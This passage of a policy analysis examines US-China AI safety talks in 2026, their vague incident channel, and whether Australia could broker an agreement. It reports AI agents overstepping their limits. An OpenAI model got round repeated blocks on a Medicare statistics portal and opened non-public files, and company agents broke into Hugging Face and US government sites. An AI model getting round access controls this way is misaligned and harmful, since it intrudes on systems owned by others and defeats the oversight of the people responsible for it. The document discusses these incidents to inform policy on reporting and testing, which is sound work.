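| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries have established it | The two sides agree on establishing it |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | The same, for AI incidents |
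| Terminology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

The texts match closely enough to show that officials had worked out the substance together. Both refer to the "next" exchange, which suggests the two governments counted the New York discussion as the first. The difference in names is probably harmless, since Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. But a future official who wanted to avoid reporting an accident could argue that the phrase has its usual, narrower meaning and that the model involved did not qualify.

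Neither text says who would lead the dialogue, how often it would meet or what it was meant to produce. The channel is even less defined. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an incident meant a stolen model, a break-in by an AI system or a market crash, and who would be responsible for the channel on each side. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that nobody had explained what kind of notification each side would give the other.

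These gaps would matter in an emergency. Suppose an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the network of a Chinese electricity supplier. The company would probably notice first, and neither text obliges it to tell Washington. If it did so, an American official would have to decide whether a private company's accident counted, find the right person in Beijing and choose how much to reveal about the model. The official in Beijing would then have to decide whether to believe this, because a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident.

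Fey and Ramsay identified this problem with go-betweens who can only pass on what the parties tell them, and it applies equally to a direct line. A warning would be more convincing if it arrived before the Chinese had found the intruder, or came with technical details that helped them remove it. The two governments could agree in advance to share such details, but have not published any arrangement to do so.

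The Chinese text also says that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. It does not specify which channel they would use if a military AI system caused an incident.

As Xi was returning to Beijing, Trump ruled out anything that would slow American development, telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that it led China by at least a year, according to CBS News. The agreement therefore does not restrict the two countries' competition in AI. A country can send and receive warnings without giving up any of its lead, so Trump could accept the channel whether or not he trusted Xi to show restraint.

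### The exchange due in November

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should protect both countries from shared risks and prevent a misunderstanding between them. He expected them to compare good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in charge, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against having illusions about the two countries' differences.

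Comparing test methods goes beyond the exchange of views promised in September, and it is unclear how this fits with Trump's refusal to open American AI to China. Bessent may have meant general procedures, such as when in a model's development to test it. Sharing techniques that draw out a model's full abilities would be more sensitive because, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, some of them can also improve the model.

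Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the APEC summit. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi wanted closer coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. The article does not mention a session of the AI dialogue.

No public record of a separate session had appeared by 6 December 2026. The absence is notable because China's commerce ministry did announce that the new Board of Trade, which the two countries also set up that year, held its first meeting by video on 13 November. Officials may have met privately, or the session may have been postponed. The two governments may also have counted the leaders' conversation as the session, which is how The Korea Times had interpreted the American text in September. That would meet the deadline, but the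 conversation lasted an hour and also covered trade and Taiwan, leaving little time to compare ways of testing models.

The Americans announced two results after Shenzhen that are missing from the Chinese account of the meeting. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. As quoted in The Straits Times, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should begin without a person. The second version would allow a drone to choose its own targets once a commander had approved the operation. Xi's line about human control fits either version, but he had been saying it before the meeting.

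The other result was Trump's statement to reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) points out that he did not describe the guardrails or say when the two sides would negotiate them. The incident channel had not obviously advanced either. The two sides had agreed in September to establish it, but The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described it as a mechanism they had agreed in principle to explore, with its scope and operation still unclear.

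### Why the two governments talked

Washington seems to have been keener than Beijing on the incident channel, which Bessent pressed for before the September summit, while Xi has consistently raised the broader principle of human control. The two sides explain American interest in opposite ways, each flattering to itself. Chinese state media and commentators said in July that the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared losing its lead, according to Asia Times (2026). Bessent had said in May that he did not think there would be any discussions if China were ahead (The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Kyle Chan of Brookings partly supports Bessent's explanation, arguing that confidence in the American lead gives Trump more room to approve talks.

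Fear of cyberattack best explains why Washington wanted talks, though a lead might make them easier to approve. In the same May interview, Bessent discussed Anthropic's Mythos model and predicted similar jumps in ability from Google and OpenAI. The Treasury was already working with the 11 largest American banks to fix weaknesses in their software and planned to do the same with smaller ones. Concern about cyberattacks would explain why a finance minister took charge of AI diplomacy, and it fits the American proposal in New York, which concerned threats to national security. Bessent has since said that attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models, so he may want the channel partly to make complaints.

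Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue in May, before the summer's accidents, so the accidents can't explain that decision. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, which may have helped turn a general conversation about AI into a plan for reporting incidents. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in November, used the OpenAI hacks to argue for a hotline. He wrote that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that a similar incident involving American or Chinese infrastructure was not a deliberate attack.

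Trade bargaining explains the timing and the choice of negotiators better than it explains the aim of the AI talks. Bessent and He were already preparing a summit that needed results, and adding AI to their agenda was easier than starting separate talks. China also wants better American chips and could use a dialogue on AI to keep asking for them. But no public evidence shows that either side traded the incident channel for a tariff cut or a chip licence. Washington tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi still called for cooperation on AI safety. Cui Fan, a Chinese economist quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks the United States wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage, and American policy that month looked consistent with his view.

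The leaders also had their own reasons. Trump has described the United States and China as a "G2" that could lead the world together, according to Brookings, and in November he said the guardrails would be for "the two of us". That view gives him little reason to invite a third country. In September he had wanted to leave AI alone. Between then and his November remarks, his party lost the midterm elections, voters of both parties opposed new data centres, and a series of technology outages led him to replace the White House's cyber director. The timing suggests that pressure at home mattered, though it does not show which of these events influenced him.

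Xi may value the meetings themselves. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese academic quoted in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), says they have achieved Beijing's goal of "dragging things out". If he is right, China is stalling. Beardsley warned that parties to a mediation sometimes do this. The United States could be stalling too, since it can point to a dialogue while its companies keep developing AI as fast as they can.

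All these motives could have operated together, and most of the evidence for them is public statements by people with something to gain. The dates narrow the possibilities somewhat, because the trade channel and concern about cyberattacks already existed when the two governments began planning the dialogue, while the summer's accidents and Trump's autumn troubles could only have affected what came later.

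### What third countries contributed

Every known discussion of AI between the two governments in 2026 took place in the United States or China. Earlier, Switzerland hosted the 2024 meeting and Peru hosted the summit in Lima, but there is no public sign that either country proposed terms or carried messages. Both leaders had reason to be in Lima for the forum anyway, and could have reached the same understanding wherever it met.

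Third countries contributed more to the trade talks that later included AI. In 2025 American and Chinese negotiators met in Geneva, London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur. Before the Kuala Lumpur round, Trump was threatening an additional 100% tariff over China's controls on rare-earth exports. KBS World's *Top Economic Policymakers from US, China Hold Talks ahead of Leaders' Summit* reports that Bessent said he expected to meet He Lifeng in Malaysia to prepare for a leaders' summit. Trump and Xi then met in Busan, South Korea. Pakistan Today's *Chinese vice premier holds call with US treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025) reports that the negotiators were still reviewing progress that December on what they had agreed in Kuala Lumpur. The Chinese text of September 2026 extends those results again.

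Malaysia and the other hosts can therefore claim to have provided good offices for trade talks that later became useful for AI. If those talks had collapsed in 2025, Bessent and He might not have had a working channel for discussing AI. But the two governments met in five cities in about six months, which suggests that no particular host was essential. Nothing on the public record shows that AI safety was discussed in Kuala Lumpur or that Malaysia suggested discussing it.

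The middle powers' Call for Control cannot have started the talks, because the leaders had agreed on them in May and officials discussed AI in New York on 20 September, the day before the call came out. The archives may yet reveal a broker who worked in private, but this is less likely than in many Cold War cases because Bessent and He were meeting in person and had no obvious need for a go-between.

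Middle powers may have contributed some of the ideas. American officials learned part of what they know about testing frontier models through joint exercises with Britain, Singapore and other members of the safety institutes' network. If Washington shares its testing methods with Beijing, it could pass on some of that work. So far, Bessent has only said that he expects an exchange.

The direct talks reach the second level of the scale. In September the two governments published nearly identical commitments, which are close enough to a joint document to count, although they did not sign one. The incident channel would reach the third level if officials had a working procedure for using it, but no public evidence shows that they do. The nuclear understanding of 2024 changed what Beijing was willing to say, but it is not known to have changed Chinese or American nuclear procedures.

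The fourth level does not apply, because there was no official broker whose absence could have made a difference. Washington and Beijing went from agreeing on a dialogue to announcing an incident channel in only four months, and third countries can claim little credit for that beyond having hosted the trade talks the year before. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, said in November that the measure of success would be whether the leaders' agreements became working arrangements. The channel still needs a written definition of an incident. A third country could draft one, but neither government has publicly asked for that.

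## Australia's attempt to act as a broker on AI, and the pressure to choose a side

Australia has its own reasons to want a definition of an AI incident. In June 2026 an AI agent run by an American company broke into an Australian government website, and the government didn't hear about it for almost three months. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the break-in that September in New York, where he was already urging the United States and China to cooperate on AI. He and his ministers have since promised new laws for frontier AI companies and a larger role for Australia in writing international rules.

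### The Medicare incident

On 18 June, researchers at OpenAI set an internal model to look for information about public spending on medicine. In *Press conference* (2026), an official transcript, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the model ran into repeated blocks on a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found a way round them. It opened public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. Albanese said there was no evidence so far that it had seen anyone's personal details.

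OpenAI gave a similar account in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, saying its models "took actions we did not intend". The models reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names. The portal was an old system, separate from Medicare itself. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", which seems a fair description of the damage.

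The notification went badly. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, OpenAI found the break-in on 11 August, during a review of its models' behaviour. It told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, by emailing an address that researchers use to report security flaws. Services Australia took another five days to alert the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber security. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts show delays and worries in Canberra too.

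The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* reports that Marles travelled to California in early September to meet Sam Altman and other technology executives. If a company with that kind of access to a friendly government still used a public mailbox, a hotline between Washington and Beijing is unlikely to work on its own, because an American official cannot warn China about an accident that no company has reported. If the news had taken as long as it did in the Medicare case, Beijing would have waited 84 days and might have found the intruder first.

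The timing of the incident also helped Albanese's argument. He learned of it on the weekend of 19 and 20 September, signed the Call for Control on 21 September and told the public about the incident two days later. When a journalist asked whether he had held the news back to support his position on AI, he replied that the government had been establishing the facts. His explanation is plausible, because the delay was short and a forensic investigation was still under way when he spoke.

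Albanese later pointed out that rogue agents had also got into American government websites. FBC News' *Government's AI hack reveal all in the timing* mentions sites belonging to the US commerce department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The American breaches are probably a better argument in Washington than anything about Medicare, because they give American officials their own reason to want faster reporting.

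### What Albanese asked the two powers to do

Albanese first appealed to the two powers in California, a few days before Trump and Xi met. After visiting Apple's headquarters, he called for a global framework like the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Sabah's *Avustralya’dan ABD ve Çin’e yapay zeka çağrısı* (2026), a Turkish report. He told Australian television that the two countries were "the big two giants" in AI and that he wanted them to cooperate. Johnson's *Australian PM Albanese urges world to act for humanity in AI race* (2026) also quotes him as saying that Trump would act in American interests but everyone needed to act in the interests of humanity.

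The comparison with nuclear weapons is loose. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep their weapons for the time being, in return for a promise to negotiate on disarmament, while every other member gives up the right to acquire any. An AI treaty closely modelled on it would mainly restrict countries without frontier developers, including Australia. It might also forbid the United States and China from passing dangerous capabilities to others. China would find that harder to accept than the United States would, because Chinese companies let anyone download their technology. Albanese wanted rules to ensure that humans "remain in control", which sounds more like a limit on what the two powers build for themselves. That would need a different model, perhaps the treaties in which Washington and Moscow limited their own arsenals.

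He returned to the subject at the UN General Assembly on 24 September. The Queenslander's *‘Only do it together’* (2026) quotes him as saying that the UN's mission "cannot be entrusted solely to the great powers", nor could it be "sub-contracted to the world's richest companies". He also spent a good part of the speech asking governments to elect Australia to the Security Council for 2029 and 2030. Global Issues' *Australia urges global cooperation on climate, AI checks and international law* (2026) reports his promise to "amplify the voices of small States and middle powers" if Australia won a seat. Governments will not vote until mid-2028, and until then Australia, as a candidate, has good reason to speak up for smaller countries.

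Brokering between two governments takes much more than urging them to cooperate. Two days before Trump and Xi met, reporters asked Albanese whether Trump's hostility to AI controls had set back his efforts. "We'll wait and see what comes out of the meeting," he said in AAP News' *'Wait and see'*, adding that it was good the two were meeting and that AI was on the agenda. His answer suggests Australia was not acting as a broker, since a government with a draft in circulation or a message to deliver would probably have been more active that week.

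Neither his remarks in New York nor the published accounts of Foreign Minister Penny Wong's November speech include an offer of a venue, a draft agreement or a channel for messages. Australian diplomats may have offered more in private, since brokers often work that way. In public, Australia took part in coalition pressure by signing the Call for Control, and neither power responded. On the scale used for the other cases, Australia's own effort has not reached the first level.

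### From data centres to frontier models

The government has been more specific about its own laws. In *AI in Australia's interests* (2026), a July speech at the University of Sydney, Albanese announced mandatory Australian Standards for AI. Most of what he described concerned the effects of building and using AI in Australia. Companies would need artists' agreement before training AI on their work. Large new data centres would have to pay for their grid connections and put at least as much energy into the grid as they took out. He created an Office of AI in his own department to coordinate the work, and aimed to introduce legislation early in 2027.

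He said little in that speech about the dangers of frontier models. He wanted to attract investment in frontier AI, and warned that legislating for every possible risk could drive it away. The Medicare incident seems to have led the government to give more weight to the risks. In November it announced a dedicated regulator, and Infostart's *Megalakul az AI-hatóság, de kell a „társadalom támogatása” is az úttörő országban* (2026) reports that the new protections would probably include mandatory reporting of AI risks and independent evaluation of the most advanced models. The government also plans to update the criminal law.

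Wong set out the foreign policy in a speech to the Senate on 24 November. She said the United States and China were competing "with less regard for the guardrails that once kept competition from tipping into conflict", according to Information Age. In advance extracts reported by The Straits Times, she said Australia would work with partners so that the race to build advanced models "does not reward speed over prudence". The mandatory protections would cover every frontier AI company operating in Australia.

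Wong said Australia could not wait for international treaties and had to act quickly itself, according to extracts from the Australian Broadcasting Corporation relayed by El Balad, an Egyptian news site. This is sensible for a country that has just had an AI agent in its servers, but it puts domestic law ahead of any work between the United States and China.

Wong cited both non-proliferation and online safety when she described Australia's record, but the two involve different kinds of influence. Australia worked on non-proliferation texts that the great powers then signed. It acted alone on online safety, banning social media accounts for children under 16 without needing any great power to agree. Albanese says more than 20 countries have followed or are following.

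Australia would find it harder to change frontier AI by example than social media. A social media company can obey an Australian law by changing its service only for Australian children, but an AI developer trains each model once for the whole world. If Australia required outside testing before a model was sold, the developer might do the tests, which would benefit every country, or it might keep the model out of a market of 27 million people. The law would have more effect if larger markets copied it. It would have the least effect on freely downloadable Chinese models, because Australians can use them even if the developer has no business in Australia.

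The planned law's duty to report incidents could be useful to Washington and Beijing. The law will have to specify what counts as an incident, who must report it, how soon and to whom, all of which the two powers have left open in their own agreement. Australia has to answer these questions for its 2027 legislation anyway, and could offer its answers to others as a draft, as it did with its text for the chemical weapons treaty. A definition that already applied to American companies in a friendly country would at least give the negotiators something to revise. The government has so far presented the reporting rule as protection for Australians.

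### The AI Safety Institute

Australia will also need people who can check what companies report. Its AI Safety Institute monitors, tests and analyses new models, and belongs to the international network that runs joint testing exercises. The safety institute has A$29.9 million in funding, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Wedding Photo in Beijing*. After the Medicare incident, experts told The Straits Times that the safety institute and the Office of AI needed more money and staff. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, said, "Currently, we have no federal oversight of AI models."

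She also wanted testers to examine how an agent reaches its goal as well as whether it succeeds. In the Medicare case, for example, an agent that returned the spending figures would have passed a test that checked only results, even if it had broken into a server to get them.

The institute joined the taskforce that Albanese set up to review the break-in, alongside the Signals Directorate and the Office of AI. That gives it evidence from a real intrusion by a frontier company's agent, collected on Australian machines, which is unusual for a small testing body. Fey and Ramsay's work suggests that a go-between needs such independent information. But Australia will not learn much about how the most capable American or Chinese models behave from one incident at an outdated portal. The British institute has tested unreleased American models and is the more obvious source of independent advice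 for now.

### The case for Australia

Australia's best asset as a broker is that it talks regularly to both the American and Chinese governments. Albanese discussed defence and tariffs with Trump by telephone in August, and Australia shares intelligence with the United States through the Five Eyes group, which also includes Britain, Canada and New Zealand. Albanese has also met Xi in Beijing. At a news conference there, published by his office as *Press conference*, he described his China policy as "cooperating wherever we can, disagreeing where we must". He noted that one in four Australian jobs depends on trade, and China is the country's largest trading partner. Both powers know that a breakdown between them would therefore hurt Australia's relations with each.

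An agreement on AI incidents would need a lot of detailed drafting, which Australian officials have done before on Cambodia and chemical weapons. Australia's Minderoo Foundation has also helped keep American and Chinese experts talking through its financial support for the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University.

Before the current diplomacy began, Wong warned the UN Security Council about the most dangerous military use of AI, the control of nuclear weapons, as Brown reports in *Australia warns AI 'challenges the future of humanity'*. Biden and Xi had already agreed on the principle of human control, and a third country might help with the technical task of turning it into procedures. This would be difficult for Australia in particular, because the procedures are highly secret and Australia relies on American nuclear weapons for protection.

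Australia's disputes with the United States might help it act as a broker. The US government has called Australia's planned changes to social media law censorship that is unfair to American companies. Australia's willingness to regulate American firms despite these objections might show Chinese officials that it isn't simply passing on American wishes. Australian ministers would have to weigh this benefit against the risk of irritating the US government, from which they also want tariff relief.

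### The case against

The military alliance with the United States is the largest obstacle to China accepting Australia as a broker. Under AUKUS, a defence pact with the United States and Britain, Australia is to receive nuclear-powered submarines. The pact's second part, Pillar 2, includes joint work on AI and autonomous systems. Australia would therefore be helping the United States build military AI while asking China to trust it as a go-between. In August 2026 Albanese said AUKUS was still "full steam ahead", according to FBC News' *Australia's Albanese says AUKUS remains 'full steam ahead'* (2026).

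Beijing's objections to the pact challenge Australia's credentials on non-proliferation. The Nightly's *Beijing warns Australia against ‘bloc confrontation’ after Albanese’s critical minerals deal* quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, as saying China opposed "anything that increases the risk of nuclear proliferation". The complaint is partly rhetorical, since the submarines will carry conventional weapons, but Chinese diplomats can use it to answer Wong when she cites non-proliferation as a reason to trust Australia on AI.

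Australian officials also show little sign of trusting Beijing. Wong's speech dealt at length with foreign interference. Mike Burgess, the head of the domestic intelligence agency ASIO, has warned that foreign adversaries may secretly seek some control over AI infrastructure. Chinese officials may well conclude that he means China. Kydd's work on biased mediators suggests that Beijing would then have good reason to doubt Australia if it vouched for American restraint.

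Muhammad Amir, a researcher at Deakin University, raises a different objection in an article for the Australian Institute of International Affairs. He argues that writing norms works in forums where wording still matters, but that Washington and Beijing are settling the important questions through export licences and limits on chips. He notes that in May 2026 the US Commerce Department cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each. Beijing then discouraged the purchases and no chips were shipped, which settled the matter, at least for the moment, without any principles from other countries.

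Amir also doubts that Australia's own policy will make it more independent. The first arrangement Australia signed under its National AI Plan, in April 2026, was a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic. He thinks such agreements tie Australian research, data and public money to an American company's infrastructure. A broker needs to understand frontier models, and working with a developer is one of the few ways to do so, but Beijing could reasonably ask what Australia would tell Anthropic in return.

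Amir's argument is stronger for chips than for safety. Australia has no say over who receives an export licence, and an agreement among middle powers would not give it one. But two governments that want a warning system must agree on how to define an AI incident. Control over licences does not settle that definition, and the skills Amir considers overrated could help with the wording.

Australia also has competitors. Singapore has already brought together experts from both powers' AI safety bodies, South Korea hosted a safety summit and the Trump–Xi meeting in Busan, and Switzerland will host the next AI summit. Each is closer to one or both capitals, or more experienced at hosting such meetings, and Singapore and Switzerland have no alliance with the United States. Another conference in Canberra would add little. Fewer countries volunteer for the tedious work of writing definitions and comparing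 test results, which a US ally such as Australia can do at meetings other countries host.

### Two rival groupings

The United States and China are each gathering countries around them, which leaves less room for countries that try to stay between the two. The United States leads Pax Silica, which is meant to secure the supply chains that AI depends on. China started the World AI Cooperation Organization and hopes to use it to shape the global AI agenda.

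| | Pax Silica | World AI Cooperation Organization |
|---|---|---|
| Leading country | United States | China |
| Main subject | Supply chains for AI, chips and minerals | AI governance, standards and help with development |
| Members include | Australia, Japan, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Kazakhstan | Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan |
| Main attraction | Technology partnerships, skilled manufacturing jobs and a place in the supply chain | A voice in setting AI standards and closer ties to a supplier of cheap, open models |
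| View of countries that join both | They cannot be trusted partners | Presents itself as open and inclusive |

Australia was among the first signatories of Pax Silica's declaration, in December 2025, and has not joined the Chinese organisation. The choice was unsurprising, since Australia mines many of the materials that the group wants to obtain outside China, and Albanese had recently signed a critical minerals deal with Trump. Australia can still talk to Beijing about AI, but it belongs to a group that, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSAT, implicitly targets China.

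The groupings recruit differently because the two powers start from different positions. Kyle Chan of Brookings told the Associated Press that Washington already has a network of allies, while Beijing has to win over third countries to build one. China has given grants or loans for projects involving AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, according to AidData, an American research laboratory. Washington can be more selective, and the State Department has said it will not regard countries as trusted members of Pax Silica if they take a substantial part in initiatives with "a competing vision" for AI.

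That condition could be read narrowly or broadly. Joining China's organisation would presumably count, but hosting a meeting that American officials also attended should not, since Washington would have agreed to it. Most of a broker's work falls between those two cases, such as sending scientists to Shanghai to discuss test methods or circulating a draft that contains Chinese wording. An Australian official planning either would probably want to check with Washington first, and Beijing would probably assume they had.

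### Kazakhstan joins both

Kazakhstan has tested how far a country can go in working with both sides. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, went to Washington in June 2026 to join Pax Silica. Three weeks later he was in Shanghai, where Kazakhstan became a founding member of the Chinese organisation. In September it also signed the Call for Control.

Kazakhstan had good commercial reasons to deal with both the United States and China. It has critical minerals and cheap electricity, and has signed an investment deal involving Nvidia, worth up to $10 billion, for what it calls a "data center valley". Local officials say Chinese direct investment reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, said the country did not want a "binary choice", but called its position "very precarious".

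The State Department's statement makes that position harder to hold, although the Associated Press does not report any penalty against Kazakhstan. Washington may prefer to leave the threat vague, since expelling a mineral supplier would damage the supply chains that Pax Silica exists to protect. It might be less patient with a country that has less to sell.

Kazakhstan has the access to both camps that Australia lacks, and so far has used that access to attract investment and gain a say in standards. Nothing suggests that it has carried a proposal on AI safety from one power to the other. To act as a broker, a country that belongs to both groups would therefore also need a proposal, the expertise to defend it and a reason to use its goodwill for something other than attracting investment.

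Indonesia has joined the Chinese organisation and wants to work with both the United States and China. "We should be able to be part of both," said Mari Pangestu, vice-chair of its National Economic Council. Singapore, where Anthropic is setting up an office, says it is considering joining. If Singapore joined and kept its ties with Washington, it would be much better placed than Australia to bring the two sides together.

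Australia could avoid part of its problem by working with one of these countries, as it did with Indonesia on the Cambodian settlement. An Australian and Indonesian draft on AI incidents would have one sponsor from each grouping, much as Spain and Costa Rica brought two regions together at the UN. That would give Beijing less reason to see the draft as American and Washington less reason to see it as Chinese. The approach would depend on the State Department accepting joint drafting with a member of the other group.

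### Chips in other people's data centres

The United States also has leverage over third countries because many of them want American chips. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, it tightened its chip rules for data centres in third countries. Whichever declarations those countries sign, their choice between the United States and China is therefore partly about hardware.

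Albanese had argued in July that geography gave Australia bargaining power. AI companies need land, energy and computing power, he said, so Australia could "set the terms". Australia can do this for where a data centre goes, how much water it uses and who pays for its electricity, but it has less control over who may use the computers inside. If the chips are American, Washington can attach conditions that Australian law cannot remove.

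This would affect one of the more promising roles for a third country, which is hosting a place where each side can watch the other's models being tested. A test centre in Australia would probably run on American chips. Chinese engineers might then need American permission to use it, and Washington could end the arrangement by withdrawing that permission. Chinese chips would avoid this problem but would raise security worries in Australia. The arrangement would last only as long as both suppliers wanted it to, so it would be safer to begin with shared test methods that each country could run on its own machines.

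### Four views of what middle powers should do

Writers disagree about how middle powers should respond. Most are concerned with access to AI, but their advice also affects how much room a broker would have to act.

Brookings wants middle powers to pool their leverage, and Amir proposes a smaller coalition of Australia, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Singapore. Its members could jointly buy computing power or take a common position on export controls for advanced chips. These countries hold important parts of the supply chain. Together they could make themselves harder to ignore, which a single middle power cannot do.

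It would have trouble also serving as a go-between, because it would be bargaining with both powers on its own behalf. Its members also have different interests. Singapore is considering the Chinese organisation, while Japan is closely aligned with the United States on advanced chips and AI standards. The members might find it easier to agree on a common test for dangerous models than on a common threat to withhold equipment. A common test would be less impressive as leverage but more useful to a broker.

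A government could instead secure its access through the alliance with the United States. Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the Associated Press that Britain and Germany may need to align with Washington to get data centres and chip deals. Much the same applies to Australia, and Albanese said in July that Five Eyes membership "gives advantages for what's ahead". An ally that American officials trust may learn more about frontier models and have its proposals considered before they become public.

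This strategy would make Beijing less inclined to listen to Australia. Australia could still help shape the American position, for instance by persuading Bessent's officials to adopt a clear definition of an incident before they next meet their Chinese counterparts. Such influence would be useful, and perhaps the most realistic kind available to a close ally, but someone else would have to win China's agreement.

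Another approach is to prepare for several possible futures rather than depend on one. Japan relies on the United States for security but will not reject cheaper Chinese models for "lower-risk applications", according to Takahiro Tsuchiya of Kyoto University of Foreign Studies. Saudi Arabia is expanding its computing power with Nvidia's chips, while the Saudi company Humain has built a platform on an open Chinese model. France supports its own developer, Mistral. Governments that do this keep working relationships with the United States and China, and their engineers learn how both countries' models behave.

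That knowledge could make them better brokers than loyal allies would be. But a government that keeps its options open also leaves each power unsure of what it will do next. South Korea's hedging over chips shows that a country can hedge while doing little to help the two powers understand each other. Australia has limited freedom to hedge, given AUKUS and its security agencies' worries about foreign interference.

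Leicht and Winter-Levy question how much any of these strategies can achieve. They write that middle powers' access to advanced AI "depends on the whims of policymakers in Washington and Beijing", and that these countries may have limited influence over AI's future. If they are right, a broker will succeed only when the two powers already want what it offers, as they did over Cambodia and chemical weapons. In the autumn of 2026, Washington and Beijing wanted a channel for AI incidents but had not worked out how to run one. Australia had recent experience of the problems that arise without such a channel, and had put its effort into asking the two powers to cooperate.
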